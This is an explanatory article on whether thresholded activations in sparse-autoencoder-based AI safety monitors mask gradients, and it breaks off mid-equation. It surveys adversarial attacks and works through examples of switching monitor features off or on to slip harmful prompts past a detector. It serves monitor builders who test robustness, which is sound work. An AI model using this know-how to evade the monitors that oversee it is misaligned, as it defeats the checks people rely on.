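# Do thresholded activations in AI safety monitors hide weaknesses from gradient-based tests?

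## Gradient-based testing, gradient masking and the monitors in question

In AI safety, a monitor is a classifier that reads a language model's inputs, outputs or internal activations and raises an alarm when it detects something unsafe, such as a request for help with a weapon. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer for a given token (a word or piece of a word). Some monitors read activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands.

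People will try to get past a monitor, so its builders attack it themselves first. The usual attack follows a gradient. The tester computes how small changes to the input affect the monitor's score, then moves the input in the direction that lowers the score. Many current SAEs contain a function that jumps from zero to a positive value at a threshold, and this jump can leave the tester without a useful gradient. A monitor might then pass because it is strong, or because the attack had no useful gradient to follow. Researchers who attack image classifiers encountered the second problem years ago and named it gradient masking.

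### Adversarial examples and how testers look for them

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system give a wrong output. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) sets out the usual formal definition. Given a natural input $x$ and a distance measure $D$, an altered input $x'$ is adversarial if $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and the system misclassifies $x'$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the change so that the right answer stays the same. If the change is small enough, a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so any other label is an error.

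For images, the common choice of $D$ is the largest change to any single pixel. Text needs a different measure because words are discrete. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) counts inserted, deleted or replaced tokens, and allows only one such change in its attacks. For some targets, the size of the change doesn't matter. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware, where the attacker may change as much as they like as long as the program still does its damage. They also note that a malware defender may care only about malicious programs that are classified as benign. A safety monitor is in much the same position, because missing a harmful request is worse than flagging a harmless one.

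Testers attack a monitor, rather than just running it on many ordinary inputs, because random trials are very bad at finding rare failures and an attacker does not sample at random. A system that fails one time in a billion has a more than 99.9% chance of getting through a million random trials without a visible failure.

Finding the worst input within the budget is an optimisation problem, and for a neural network it is usually intractable to solve exactly. Testers therefore approximate. The standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

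$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output of the system (with parameters $\theta$) gets further from the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The tester uses only the sign of each gradient component, moving each coordinate by a step $\alpha$ in that direction, and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which returns the result to the nearest point within the budget.

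A toy monitor with two inputs illustrates the method. Its score is $2x_1 - x_2$, and it raises an alarm at 0.5 or above. The input (0.50, 0.30) scores 0.70, which triggers the alarm. The tester can change each coordinate by at most 0.10 in total and uses a step of 0.06. To lower the score, the tester uses its negative as the loss, which has gradient (−2, +1) and signs (−1, +1). The first step reaches (0.44, 0.36), which scores 0.52 and still triggers the alarm. The second step would reach (0.38, 0.42), but both coordinates exceed the budget, so the projection moves the point to (0.40, 0.40). This scores 0.40, which doesn't trigger the alarm.

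Real loss surfaces are curved, so a search that only climbs can stop on a minor peak. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. The conjecture helped make PGD the default, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. But the conjecture covers only attackers who use gradients, and the experiments behind it used networks whose gradients gave the search a useful direction.

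### What the tester can see

Testers differ in what they know about their target, and Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sort attacks accordingly.

A white-box tester has the whole system, parameters included, and can compute gradients directly. This is the setting of PGD.

A score-only tester sees only the system's output score, but can still estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes. Changing one coordinate at a time takes 120,001 queries to estimate a single gradient for a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). SPSA uses fewer queries. It changes all coordinates at once, each up or down at random, compares the resulting score with the score for the opposite change, and averages over many such pairs.

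A decision-only tester sees only whether the monitor raises an alarm. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues needs only that verdict and uses no gradients. It starts from an input that already fools the system, however far it is from the original. It then takes random steps along the boundary between inputs that fool the system and inputs that don't, keeping only steps that still fool it as it moves closer to the original. Against VGG-19, a standard image network, its median squared distortion was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, between the 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ of two strong white-box attacks.

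A tester can also use a transfer attack, which means building fooling inputs on one model and trying them on another. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent inputs to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind and trained a substitute network on the labels it returned. They then built fooling inputs against the substitute, and MetaMind's classifier got 84.24% of them wrong.

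A white-box tester can do everything that testers with less access can do, so white-box attacks should succeed at least as often as other attacks. When they succeed less often, the most likely explanation is that the gradient was misleading.

### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues use the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest stored example. The label stays constant across whole regions and then switches, so an attacker has no slope to follow. Yet attackers had already fooled such classifiers by building adversarial examples on a smoothed version and using them against the original. The model is still sensitive in some directions, and an attacker can find them by other means.

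Their experiments include a comparison that separates masking from robustness rather neatly. They trained a classifier on adversarial examples with a small budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. The direct white-box attack succeeded 10.12% of the time, while inputs transferred from a substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. That is the wrong way round, and it means the low direct figure flattered the classifier. When they trained with a budget of 0.3 instead, the direct attack succeeded 0.91% of the time and the transferred one 1.31%. This time the second method also came back nearly empty-handed, which is what one would expect from a classifier that had really become harder to fool at that distance. (With a larger attack budget of 0.4, the direct attack on this second classifier reached 29.56% and the transferred one only 10.30%, the normal order.)

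Gradient masking can arise without anyone intending it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examines Inception v3, an image classifier, after training against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Such training can reach a low loss either by making the network robust or by curving the loss surface near each training image so that a single gradient step produces a harmless change to the image.

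The results support the second explanation. The trained network misclassified 26.6% of attacked images and 22.0% of untouched ones, while an ordinary copy misclassified 69.6% of attacked images. But when Tramèr and colleagues used half the perturbation budget for a random step before computing the gradient, the trained network's error rate rose to 64.8%. Perturbations computed on a different network, Inception v4, were also more effective than the original white-box attack, producing a 36.3% error rate. The trained network's gradients had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary copy, so a tester who checked only for vanishing gradients would have missed the problem.

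The definition of gradient masking has widened to include such cases. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, counts gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction as masked. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that results from a defence's design rather than from training. An SAE with a jump in its activation function would fit the narrower term, although its designers added the jump for reasons unrelated to attackers.

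### No fooling input, or a failed search

When a gradient attack fails to find an input that fools the monitor, either no such input exists within the budget or one exists and the search missed it. The attack's result is the same in both cases, which makes a failed attack hard to interpret.

Goodfellow illustrates this by putting a staircase function, $h(x) = \mathrm{ceil}(cx)/c$, in front of a model. The function rounds the input up to the next multiple of $1/c$. With $c = 255$, the model loses a little precision but otherwise behaves as before and keeps all its weaknesses. Its gradient, however, is now zero almost everywhere.

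The same thing works with a monitor's score. For example, a monitor might round its single input $x$ up to the next multiple of 0.25 and raise an alarm if the resulting score is 0.75 or above. An input of 0.60 would then score 0.75 and set off the alarm.

With a budget of 0.05, the tester can reach any value from 0.55 to 0.65. These all round up to 0.75 too, so the monitor is perfectly robust at this budget. PGD computes a gradient of zero, stays where it is and correctly finds no attack.

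With a larger budget of 0.15, the tester can lower the input to 0.45. Every input from 0.45 to 0.50 scores 0.50 and raises no alarm. These fooling inputs make up a sixth of the allowed range, but PGD again computes a gradient of zero, so it stays where it is and finds none of them.

Several remedies work on this toy example. A tester could ignore the rounding when computing the gradient and treat the score as $x$. The slope is then 1, and PGD moves down to 0.45. This is a surrogate gradient, the gradient of a smooth function that stands in for one with no useful gradient. A tester who sees only scores could compare the scores at 0.45 and 0.75, which are 0.50 and 0.75, and learn that lowering $x$ lowers the score. The two inputs must be far enough apart, because the scores at 0.55 and 0.65 are equal and the estimated gradient is zero again. Random starting points would also hit a fooling input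 one time in six here, but in thousands of dimensions the fooling region can be a vanishingly small share of the allowed space.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, quantify this distinction. Let $L$ be the average loss on the worst inputs within the budget, and $\hat{L}$ the average loss on the inputs that a particular attack finds. They call the difference $L - \hat{L}$ the model's obscurity to that attack. No attack can find anything worse than the worst input, so the difference is never negative, and a weak test can only make a system look better than it is. Nobody can compute $L$ for a large network, so nobody can measure obscurity directly. But if a stronger attack finds inputs with a higher average loss, the difference between the two attacks' average losses is a lower bound on the model's obscurity to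 the first attack.

Uesato and colleagues also suggest asking a more practical question, which is whether an evaluation would have found fooling inputs if the model had any. A crude check is to make the attack trivially easy. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses an attack with a budget large enough to turn every pixel the same grey, which leaves nothing to classify. Accuracy should then fall to zero, so a network that keeps some accuracy under a gradient attack of that size is almost certainly masking its gradients.

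### How a monitor reads activations

The simplest monitor on activations is a linear probe. It takes the activation $h$, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, adds the results up, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The alarm goes off when $p$ exceeds some cut-off. That cut-off is itself a jump, but a harmless one for a white-box tester, who can attack $p$ and ignore the alarm. From $p$ back to the activation, and from there back through the language model, there is a gradient at every stage. (The tokens themselves are discrete, so an attack on text still has to turn gradients into word choices, with or without an SAE.)

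The other design puts an SAE between the activation and the probe. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) presents a malicious-prompt detector for Llama-3.1-8B in both designs. The first version reads the raw activation of the final layer at the last token of the user's message. The second reads the 131,072 features of an SAE at a slightly earlier layer.

An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, with $x$ now standing for the activation, they are

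$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$
$$\hat{x}(f) = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder, which computes one number per feature, the pre-activation, and applies the activation function $\sigma$ to get the feature's strength. The second line is the decoder. Each feature has a fixed direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of those directions, weighted by strength, plus a constant. A monitor uses only the first line, but training uses both because the SAE is trained to reconstruct $x$ accurately while keeping most features at zero.

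An SAE has far more features than the activation has numbers, so unless most features are kept at zero, it could rebuild any activation in infinitely many ways, and no single feature would have to mean anything. The hope is that an activation is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions from a very large set, and that an SAE limited to a few features at a time will learn those directions. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, sparsity here means that few features are active for any given token, while the activation itself is still dense.

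A monitor that relies on only twenty features is appealing because a person can look up what each one usually responds to. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fits similar probes, though to classify news topics and sentiment rather than for safety. It selects the 1, 20 or 100 features whose on/off state reveals most about the label, then fits a logistic regression on their strengths. The output of such a probe depends heavily on which features are on, so the obvious attack is to push the right few across their thresholds.

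The jump comes from the choice of $\sigma$. The older choice, ReLU, sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that this creates a trade-off between removing false positives and reconstructing the input accurately. Suppose a feature's pre-activation is about 2.0 when its concept is present and about 0.3 when it is absent. ReLU outputs the 0.3, so the feature is on when it should be off. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes the false positive, but it also reduces the true value to 1.5, which makes the reconstruction worse. JumpReLU avoids this trade-off because it outputs zero up to a threshold and the unchanged pre-activation above it. With the threshold at 0.5, the feature outputs 2.0 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent.

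The gain also holds on a real model. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations from Gemma 2 9B more faithfully than gated SAEs (where one computation decides whether a feature is on and another how strongly), and at least as faithfully as top-k SAEs (which keep only the k largest values). All three designs separate the decision that a feature is on from the estimate of its strength. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats JumpReLU and a variant of top-k as the state of the art and ReLU as the traditional design. Safety work still uses ReLU, though. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) trains plain ReLU SAEs with 16,384 features, so not every monitor that uses an SAE contains a jump.

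A jump makes an SAE sparser and more faithful, but it may also make robustness tests of a monitor built on that SAE misleading. Li and colleagues warn that a user could craft prompts that manipulate SAE features and so evade safety systems that depend on them. A builder who took a failed gradient attack as evidence of robustness would not expect this. The staircase shows that such a failure is possible in principle, but the analogy may not carry over to JumpReLU features, because a staircase is flat on every step while a JumpReLU feature keeps an ordinary slope above its threshold. The evidence comes from the mathematics of the jump, re-tests of older image-classifier defences, experiments on networks made of step functions, attacks on SAEs themselves and the record of monitors in use.

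## What a jump does to the gradient

Goodfellow's staircase has a slope of zero on every step, so a gradient attack on it never moves. JumpReLU is a milder case, because it is flat on only one side of its threshold. The function it replaced, ReLU, turns a pre-activation $z$ into

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

and has slope 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative. JumpReLU multiplies the pre-activation by a step:

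$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z-\theta)$$

$H$ is the Heaviside function, which equals 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, and $\theta > 0$ is the threshold. The derivative with respect to $z$ is

$$H(z-\theta) + \theta\,\delta(z-\theta)$$

where $\delta$ is the Dirac delta, a spike with no width and an area of one. Calculus uses it to record an instantaneous rise, and the factor $\theta$ makes the spike's area equal to the height of the jump.

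Backpropagation, the routine that deep-learning software uses to compute gradients, finds the slope only at the current input. Away from the threshold, that slope is 1 or 0. The sample code that Rajamanoharan and colleagues published for JumpReLU returns this 1 or 0 as the gradient for the input. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) give the same derivative in *Circuits Updates* for the SAEs that Anthropic trains. A tester who uses the default code to attack a monitor built on such an SAE therefore gets a gradient that leaves out the spike at the threshold.

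Rewriting the function shows what the tester loses:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z-\theta) + \theta\,H(z-\theta)$$

The thresholded activation is a ReLU with its corner moved to the threshold, plus a step of height $\theta$. Backpropagation gives the correct slope for the ReLU and zero for the step. So if a monitor computes a weighted sum of features, PGD on that monitor follows the gradients of a different monitor, in which every active feature is smaller by $\theta$.

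This matters more for features that are usually only slightly above their thresholds. With a threshold of 1, the jump accounts for five sixths of a feature's strength at 1.2 and a tenth at 10.

### Switching features off and on

Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of 1.2, and the probe multiplies it by a readout weight of 2. The feature then adds 2.4 to the monitor's score. The gradient with respect to the pre-activation is 2, so by a gradient-based estimate, lowering the pre-activation by 0.2, to the threshold, should lower the score by 0.4. But the feature switches off at the threshold, so the score drops by the full 2.4. The estimate is too small by a factor of six, but its sign is right, so an attacker who follows the gradient lowers the score by more than estimated.

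Now suppose the pre-activation is 0.8 and the readout weight is −2. (The feature might respond to fiction, which the probe has learned to associate with harmlessness.) Raising the pre-activation by slightly more than 0.2 would switch the feature on and lower the score by 2.0, but the gradient is zero. It would also be zero if the pre-activation were −50, so the tester can't use the gradient to tell whether a feature is close to switching on.

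Switching a feature off therefore has a usable gradient, but switching one on has none. The gradient is still useful for testing a safety monitor, because a harmful prompt that triggers the alarm already has some alarm features on, and the attacker wants them off. It doesn't help an attacker who wants to add reassuring features, or to cause false alarms by switching on alarm features in harmless text.

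Even for switching features off, though, a gradient with the right sign isn't always enough, because the attacker can move the activation only a limited distance and must divide that movement among several features. Suppose two active features each have a threshold of 1, and their encoder weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Feature A has a pre-activation of 1.05 and a readout weight of 1. Feature B has a pre-activation of 5 and a readout weight of 1.5. The attacker can move the activation by a total distance of 0.06.

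The gradient is larger for B because B has the larger readout weight. Following the gradient lowers A by 0.033 and B by 0.050, which leaves both features on and reduces the score by about 0.11. If the attacker had used the whole perturbation on A, A would have dropped to 0.99 and switched off, and the score would have fallen by 1.05. The gradient is the correct local slope, nonzero and free of noise, but following it produces a reduction only about a tenth of the largest one available.

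### What the jump adds to ordinary sparsity

ReLU is also flat below zero, so a feature with a pre-activation of −0.2 gives the attacker no gradient for switching it on. An SAE of any design keeps nearly all its features off for a given token. Much of the problem described above therefore comes from sparsity and would also arise with a plain ReLU SAE.

The jump increases the change in score that the gradient can fail to predict when a feature is off. If an attacker happens to push a ReLU feature 0.01 past its corner, the feature's output is 0.01, and with a readout weight of 2 the score changes by 0.02. The same push past a JumpReLU threshold of 1 produces an output of 1.01 and changes the score by 2.02. With ReLU, the unpredicted change is at most the readout weight times the distance moved, but with JumpReLU an arbitrarily small move can add the threshold $\theta$ times the readout weight.

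JumpReLU is also flat between zero and the threshold, where a ReLU with the same encoder would have slope 1. The features nearest to switching on are in that range. The SAE still contains the information an attacker needs, because the pre-activation is a linear function of the activation and has a gradient everywhere. A monitor can also use the pre-activation directly. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained probes on an SAE for GPT-4o to detect harassment and violence, among other things. They took each feature's highest value over all tokens and found that probes on the pre-activations did as well as probes on the thresholded features, so the jump wasn't needed for accuracy on those tasks.

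### Gates and competition

In the gated SAE that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced, a feature's strength is

$$f = H(\pi_{gate})\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{mag})$$

where $\pi_{gate} = w_{gate}\cdot x + b_{gate}$ decides whether the feature is on and $\pi_{mag} = w_{mag}\cdot x + b_{mag}$ decides how strongly. (For simplicity this folds the constant that the encoder subtracts from $x$ into the biases.) When both numbers are positive, backpropagation returns $w_{mag}$ as the gradient with respect to the activation, and otherwise it returns zero. It leaves out the gate's dependence on the input altogether.

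That could mislead a tester badly if the gate and the magnitude responded to different inputs. Suppose the gate's pre-activation is $x_1 - 1$ and the magnitude's is $x_2$. At the point (1.1, 3), the feature is on with strength 3. The gradient there is nonzero only in $x_2$, so a tester who follows it has to lower $x_2$ by 3 to turn the feature off. Lowering $x_1$ by just 0.1 would also turn it off, by closing the gate.

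The design rules this out in practice, because Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues force the two sets of weights to point in the same direction and let only their lengths and the biases differ. Lowering the magnitude therefore lowers the gate too. A gated feature is then mathematically a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of $b_{mag} - r\,b_{gate}$, where $r$ is the ratio of the two lengths. Everything above about JumpReLU applies to it when that threshold is positive.

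Top-k activations have a stranger gap. The function is

$$\mathrm{TopK}(z)_j = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and backpropagation gives each of the $k$ winners a slope of 1 with respect to its own pre-activation and a slope of 0 with respect to everyone else's. But whether a feature wins depends on the others. Suppose $k = 2$ and three features have pre-activations of 3.0, 1.2 and 1.1. The monitor reads only the middle one, with a readout weight of 2, so the score is 2.4. The gradient with respect to the third feature is zero. Raise that feature by slightly more than 0.1, however, and it takes the second place. The middle feature goes to zero and so does the score, though nobody touched the middle feature.

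So with top-k, an attacker can switch off an alarm feature by switching on an irrelevant one, and the gradient doesn't reflect that route. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed the same function as a defence for image classifiers in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. They wanted this effect, and they prove that it is common in wide layers. They point out that the linear pieces of a ReLU network meet at their edges, while those of a top-k network do not. They also find that the jumps get larger as the share of units kept gets smaller, because the values that change places are then higher. Most of their networks kept a sizeable share of units, and they needed a special training schedule to go below about a fifth. The SAE that Tillman and Mossing used keeps a far smaller share, 64 of roughly 512,000 features.

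Tillman and Mossing trained their SAE with top-k, then replaced the function with a JumpReLU for monitoring, setting one shared threshold so that 64 features were active per token on average. They did this because a fixed threshold let them compute each feature without the others. It also means that features no longer compete for a place in the top k. A tester therefore needs to know which function the finished monitor uses, which may not be the one in the SAE's name.

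### Training has a different problem

If the jump spoils gradients, it may seem odd that anyone can train a JumpReLU SAE by gradient descent. But training needs gradients with respect to the SAE's parameters, and the troublesome one is the threshold. The training loss of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' JumpReLU SAE is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active features})$$

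The threshold appears in the training loss only inside step functions. If a feature's pre-activation is 1.2, raising its threshold from 1.00 to 1.01 doesn't change the loss, so the derivative is zero. The weights of an active feature still receive an ordinary gradient from the reconstruction error, but the threshold receives none from any activation, so gradient descent would leave it at its initial value.

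Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this by noticing that the average loss over many activations does change. When the threshold rises a little, a few activations that used to switch the feature on no longer do. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the threshold of feature $i$ is

$$\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\,2\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x}) \mid z_i = \theta_i\right] - \lambda\right) p_i(\theta_i)$$

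Here $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, which measures how often they fall very close to it. The expectation is the reconstruction error caused by losing the feature in those cases, and $\lambda$ is the penalty avoided. If the error is larger than the penalty, the derivative is positive and training lowers the threshold.

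Nobody can observe activations exactly at the threshold, so the method uses those inside a small window around it. In code this takes the form of a straight-through estimator, which runs the real function forwards and substitutes an invented derivative on the way back:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) \;:=\; -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}\quad\text{if } |z-\theta| < \frac{\varepsilon}{2}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

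With a threshold of 1 and a window of width $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an activation whose pre-activation is 1.03 contributes −10, and one at 1.2 contributes nothing. A narrow window makes the estimate noisy because few activations fall in it, and a wide one makes it biased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on 0.001, with batches of 4,096 activations. The method remains in use: *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same obstacle and the same kind of window for JumpReLU SAEs on the Qwen3 language models. (Researchers train spiking neural networks, whose units output a bare step, with similar stand-ins.)

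The invented derivative applies only to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say in a code comment that they do not apply it to the input. Conerly and colleagues let the straight-through gradient reach all the SAE's parameters during training, but their derivative with respect to the pre-activation is still 1 or 0. An attacker therefore faces the same flat region below the threshold in a finished SAE, however well it was trained.

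Training shares the attacker's problem in one case. A feature that is off passes no gradient to its own encoder weights, so a feature that never switches on can't learn to. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of features died this way without countermeasures. With better initial weights and an extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million features. Gated SAEs also need an extra loss, because the step blocks the gradient to the gate's weights. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues pass the gate's pre-activations through a plain ReLU and train them to reconstruct the activation on their own.

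Anthropic's remedy is a small penalty on inactive features, which *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) writes in terms of the pre-activation:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

This term has a constant slope for every feature below its threshold, however far below, so it pulls all of them upwards. It makes a noticeable difference in training. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that the original method needed around two billion tokens and looked broken for the first billion, while Anthropic's version behaved normally. A tester who wants to switch a feature on faces the same flat region, and could add a term of this form to the attack's loss.

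### Averaging over noise

The builders made the thresholds trainable by averaging over many activations. A tester with only one prompt can get a similar effect by averaging over noisy versions of it, but how they average matters a lot.

Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a pre-activation $z$, and let $a = (z-\theta)/\sigma$ be its distance above the threshold in units of noise. Write $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\varphi$ for its density. The noisy pre-activation is above the threshold with probability $\Phi(a)$, and the average output is

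$$F(z) = z\,\Phi(a) + \sigma\,\varphi(a)$$

To get the slope, differentiate with respect to $z$, using $da/dz = 1/\sigma$ and $\varphi'(a) = -a\,\varphi(a)$:

$$F'(z) = \Phi(a) + \frac{z}{\sigma}\varphi(a) - a\,\varphi(a)$$

Since $z - \sigma a = \theta$, this simplifies to

$$F'(z) = \Phi(a) + \frac{\theta}{\sigma}\,\varphi(a)$$

The term $\Phi(a)$ is the share of noisy copies above the threshold, where the slope is 1. The term $(\theta/\sigma)\varphi(a)$ is the height of the jump times the density of noisy copies at the threshold. This second term is a smoothed version of the spike that backpropagation dropped.

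With a threshold of 1, noise of 0.5 and a pre-activation of 0.5, $a = -1$ and the smoothed slope is 0.16 + 2 × 0.24, or about 0.64. The plain gradient at 0.5 is 0. A tester who backpropagates through many noisy copies and averages the gradients gets 0.16, because the gradient is 1 for the 16% of copies above the threshold and 0 for the rest. Using more copies doesn't help, because the average converges to 0.16, a quarter of the true smoothed slope.

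No noisy copy ever lands exactly on the threshold, so none of the copies' gradients contains the spike, and neither does their average. The difference between two copies' outputs does include the jump if the copies are on opposite sides of the threshold, without anyone computing a slope there. For example, copies at 1.25 and −0.25 have outputs of 1.25 and 0. The standard estimate from outputs multiplies each copy's output by the noise added to that copy and divides by the variance of the noise, $\sigma^2$. Its average is exactly $F'(z)$.

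Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues prove this more generally for robot control in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022). Similar jumps occur there when a simulated hand touches or misses an object. Gradient estimates computed from function values are correct on average with or without jumps. Averaged gradients are correct only when the function is continuous, which is why they work for ReLU. For a bare step, all the sampled gradients are zero, so their variance is also zero, and a tester who judges the estimate by its variance would wrongly conclude that it is perfect.

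Estimating the correct slope takes more samples. In the example above, a single estimate from the function's value has a standard deviation of about 1.7 around its mean of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for a single backpropagated gradient. The tester would need about 700 noisy copies to reduce the error to a tenth of the slope, even with only one pre-activation. The noise also has to be large enough to reach the threshold. With $\sigma = 0.1$ instead of 0.5, the smoothed slope at 0.5 is about 0.000015, which is too small to detect with any realistic number of copies.

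Replacing the jump with a very steep ramp makes the function continuous, so averaged gradients become correct in theory. Suh and colleagues show why they can still fail in practice, a problem they call empirical bias. If the ramp in the example is 0.001 wide, its slope is about 1,000, but only one noisy copy in roughly 2,000 lands on it. A tester who averages 100 copies has a 95% chance of missing the ramp and getting something near 0.16 again. A window of that width works in training because the builders average over thousands of activations at every step for billions of tokens, but a tester attacking one prompt needs a much wider ramp.

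A search that uses the biased average can also stop in the wrong place. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives an example with a single variable $u$ and a reward of $-u^2/2$, plus 1 whenever $u$ plus standard Gaussian noise is at least zero. The averaged gradient is $-u$, which vanishes at $u = 0$, but the true slope there is about 0.40 and the true maximum is near $u = 0.37$. A tester would see the gradient shrink to zero and conclude that the attack had converged. *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models* (2018) corrects the bias by constructing an unbiased estimator for functions that, like JumpReLU, are smooth inside each region and break only at the boundaries.

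It isn't clear how often this bias ruins a search in practice. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) returns to the robot-control problem with two methods. The first looks for jumps by testing whether the function's values vary more than its gradients can account for, and falls back on function values if they do. It helped on small problems built around a jump. The second mixes the two kinds of estimate according to their noise, without checking for jumps. It still did well on standard robotics tasks, and Onoda and colleagues conclude that the bias mattered little there.

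The term missing from the gradient could be large or negligible in a monitor. It is $(\theta/\sigma)\varphi(a)$, which is large when the features that decide the verdict are near their thresholds and negligible when they are far away.

### When a threshold gives real protection

A zero gradient can also correctly indicate that no change within the budget has an effect, as it did on the staircase with the smaller budget. For a JumpReLU feature, this happens when the feature is too far below its threshold for any such change to switch it on.

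The condition is easy to state. A change $\delta$ to the activation moves a feature's pre-activation by $w\cdot\delta$, where $w$ is the feature's row of encoder weights, and this is never more than the length of $w$ times the length of $\delta$. If the attacker can move the activation by a distance of at most $r$, the feature cannot switch as long as

$$|z - \theta| > \lVert w\rVert\, r$$

The bound is tight, since an attacker who moves straight along $w$ achieves the full amount. Dividing the distance from the threshold by the length of $w$ therefore gives the smallest change that can switch the feature. Here is a monitor that reads three features, all with a threshold of 1 and with perpendicular encoder weights:

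| Feature | Pre-activation | Length of encoder weights | Readout weight | Smallest change that switches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (on) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| B (off) | 0.4 | 1.0 | −1 | 0.60 |
| C (off) | 0.9 | 0.8 | −3 | 0.125 |

With a budget of 0.1, no unit can switch on or off. The score is then a linear function of the activation throughout the attacker's range, so the gradient is exact and PGD finds the true worst case, a drop of 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. A tester would be right to report that this monitor is robust at this budget.

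Doubling the budget to 0.2 lets C switch on. An attacker who uses the whole budget on C raises its pre-activation to 1.06 and lowers the score by 3.18. The same gradient attack lowers the score by only 0.20, which looks like a smooth continuation from the smaller budget. It doesn't activate C because C's slope is zero and moving along A's weights doesn't affect C.

The threshold gives some protection in this example. With the same encoder and a plain ReLU, B and C would both be on, and a tiny change to the activation could change the score through them. JumpReLU makes the monitor steadier against small changes but more fragile against slightly larger ones. A tester can calculate the size of change at which the monitor becomes more fragile without running an attack, because the pre-activations, thresholds and encoder weights are all known. This takes twenty divisions per token for a monitor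 that reads twenty features.

Top-k needs a different condition, because there the threshold moves. Feature $i$ cannot overtake feature $j$ as long as

$$z_j - z_i > \lVert w_j - w_i\rVert\, r$$

and a tester has to check this for every winner that the monitor reads against every loser. In the earlier example the gap was 0.1. If the two features' encoder weights are perpendicular and have length one, a change of 0.07 is enough to swap them.

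These conditions keep features from switching, but the monitor's verdict could still change because the active features get weaker. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, combine the two concerns in one guarantee, for an older kind of sparse encoder. Instead of applying a threshold to a linear function, their encoder solves a small optimisation problem for each input $x$. It looks for the code $c$ that minimises

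$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dc\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert c\rVert_1$$

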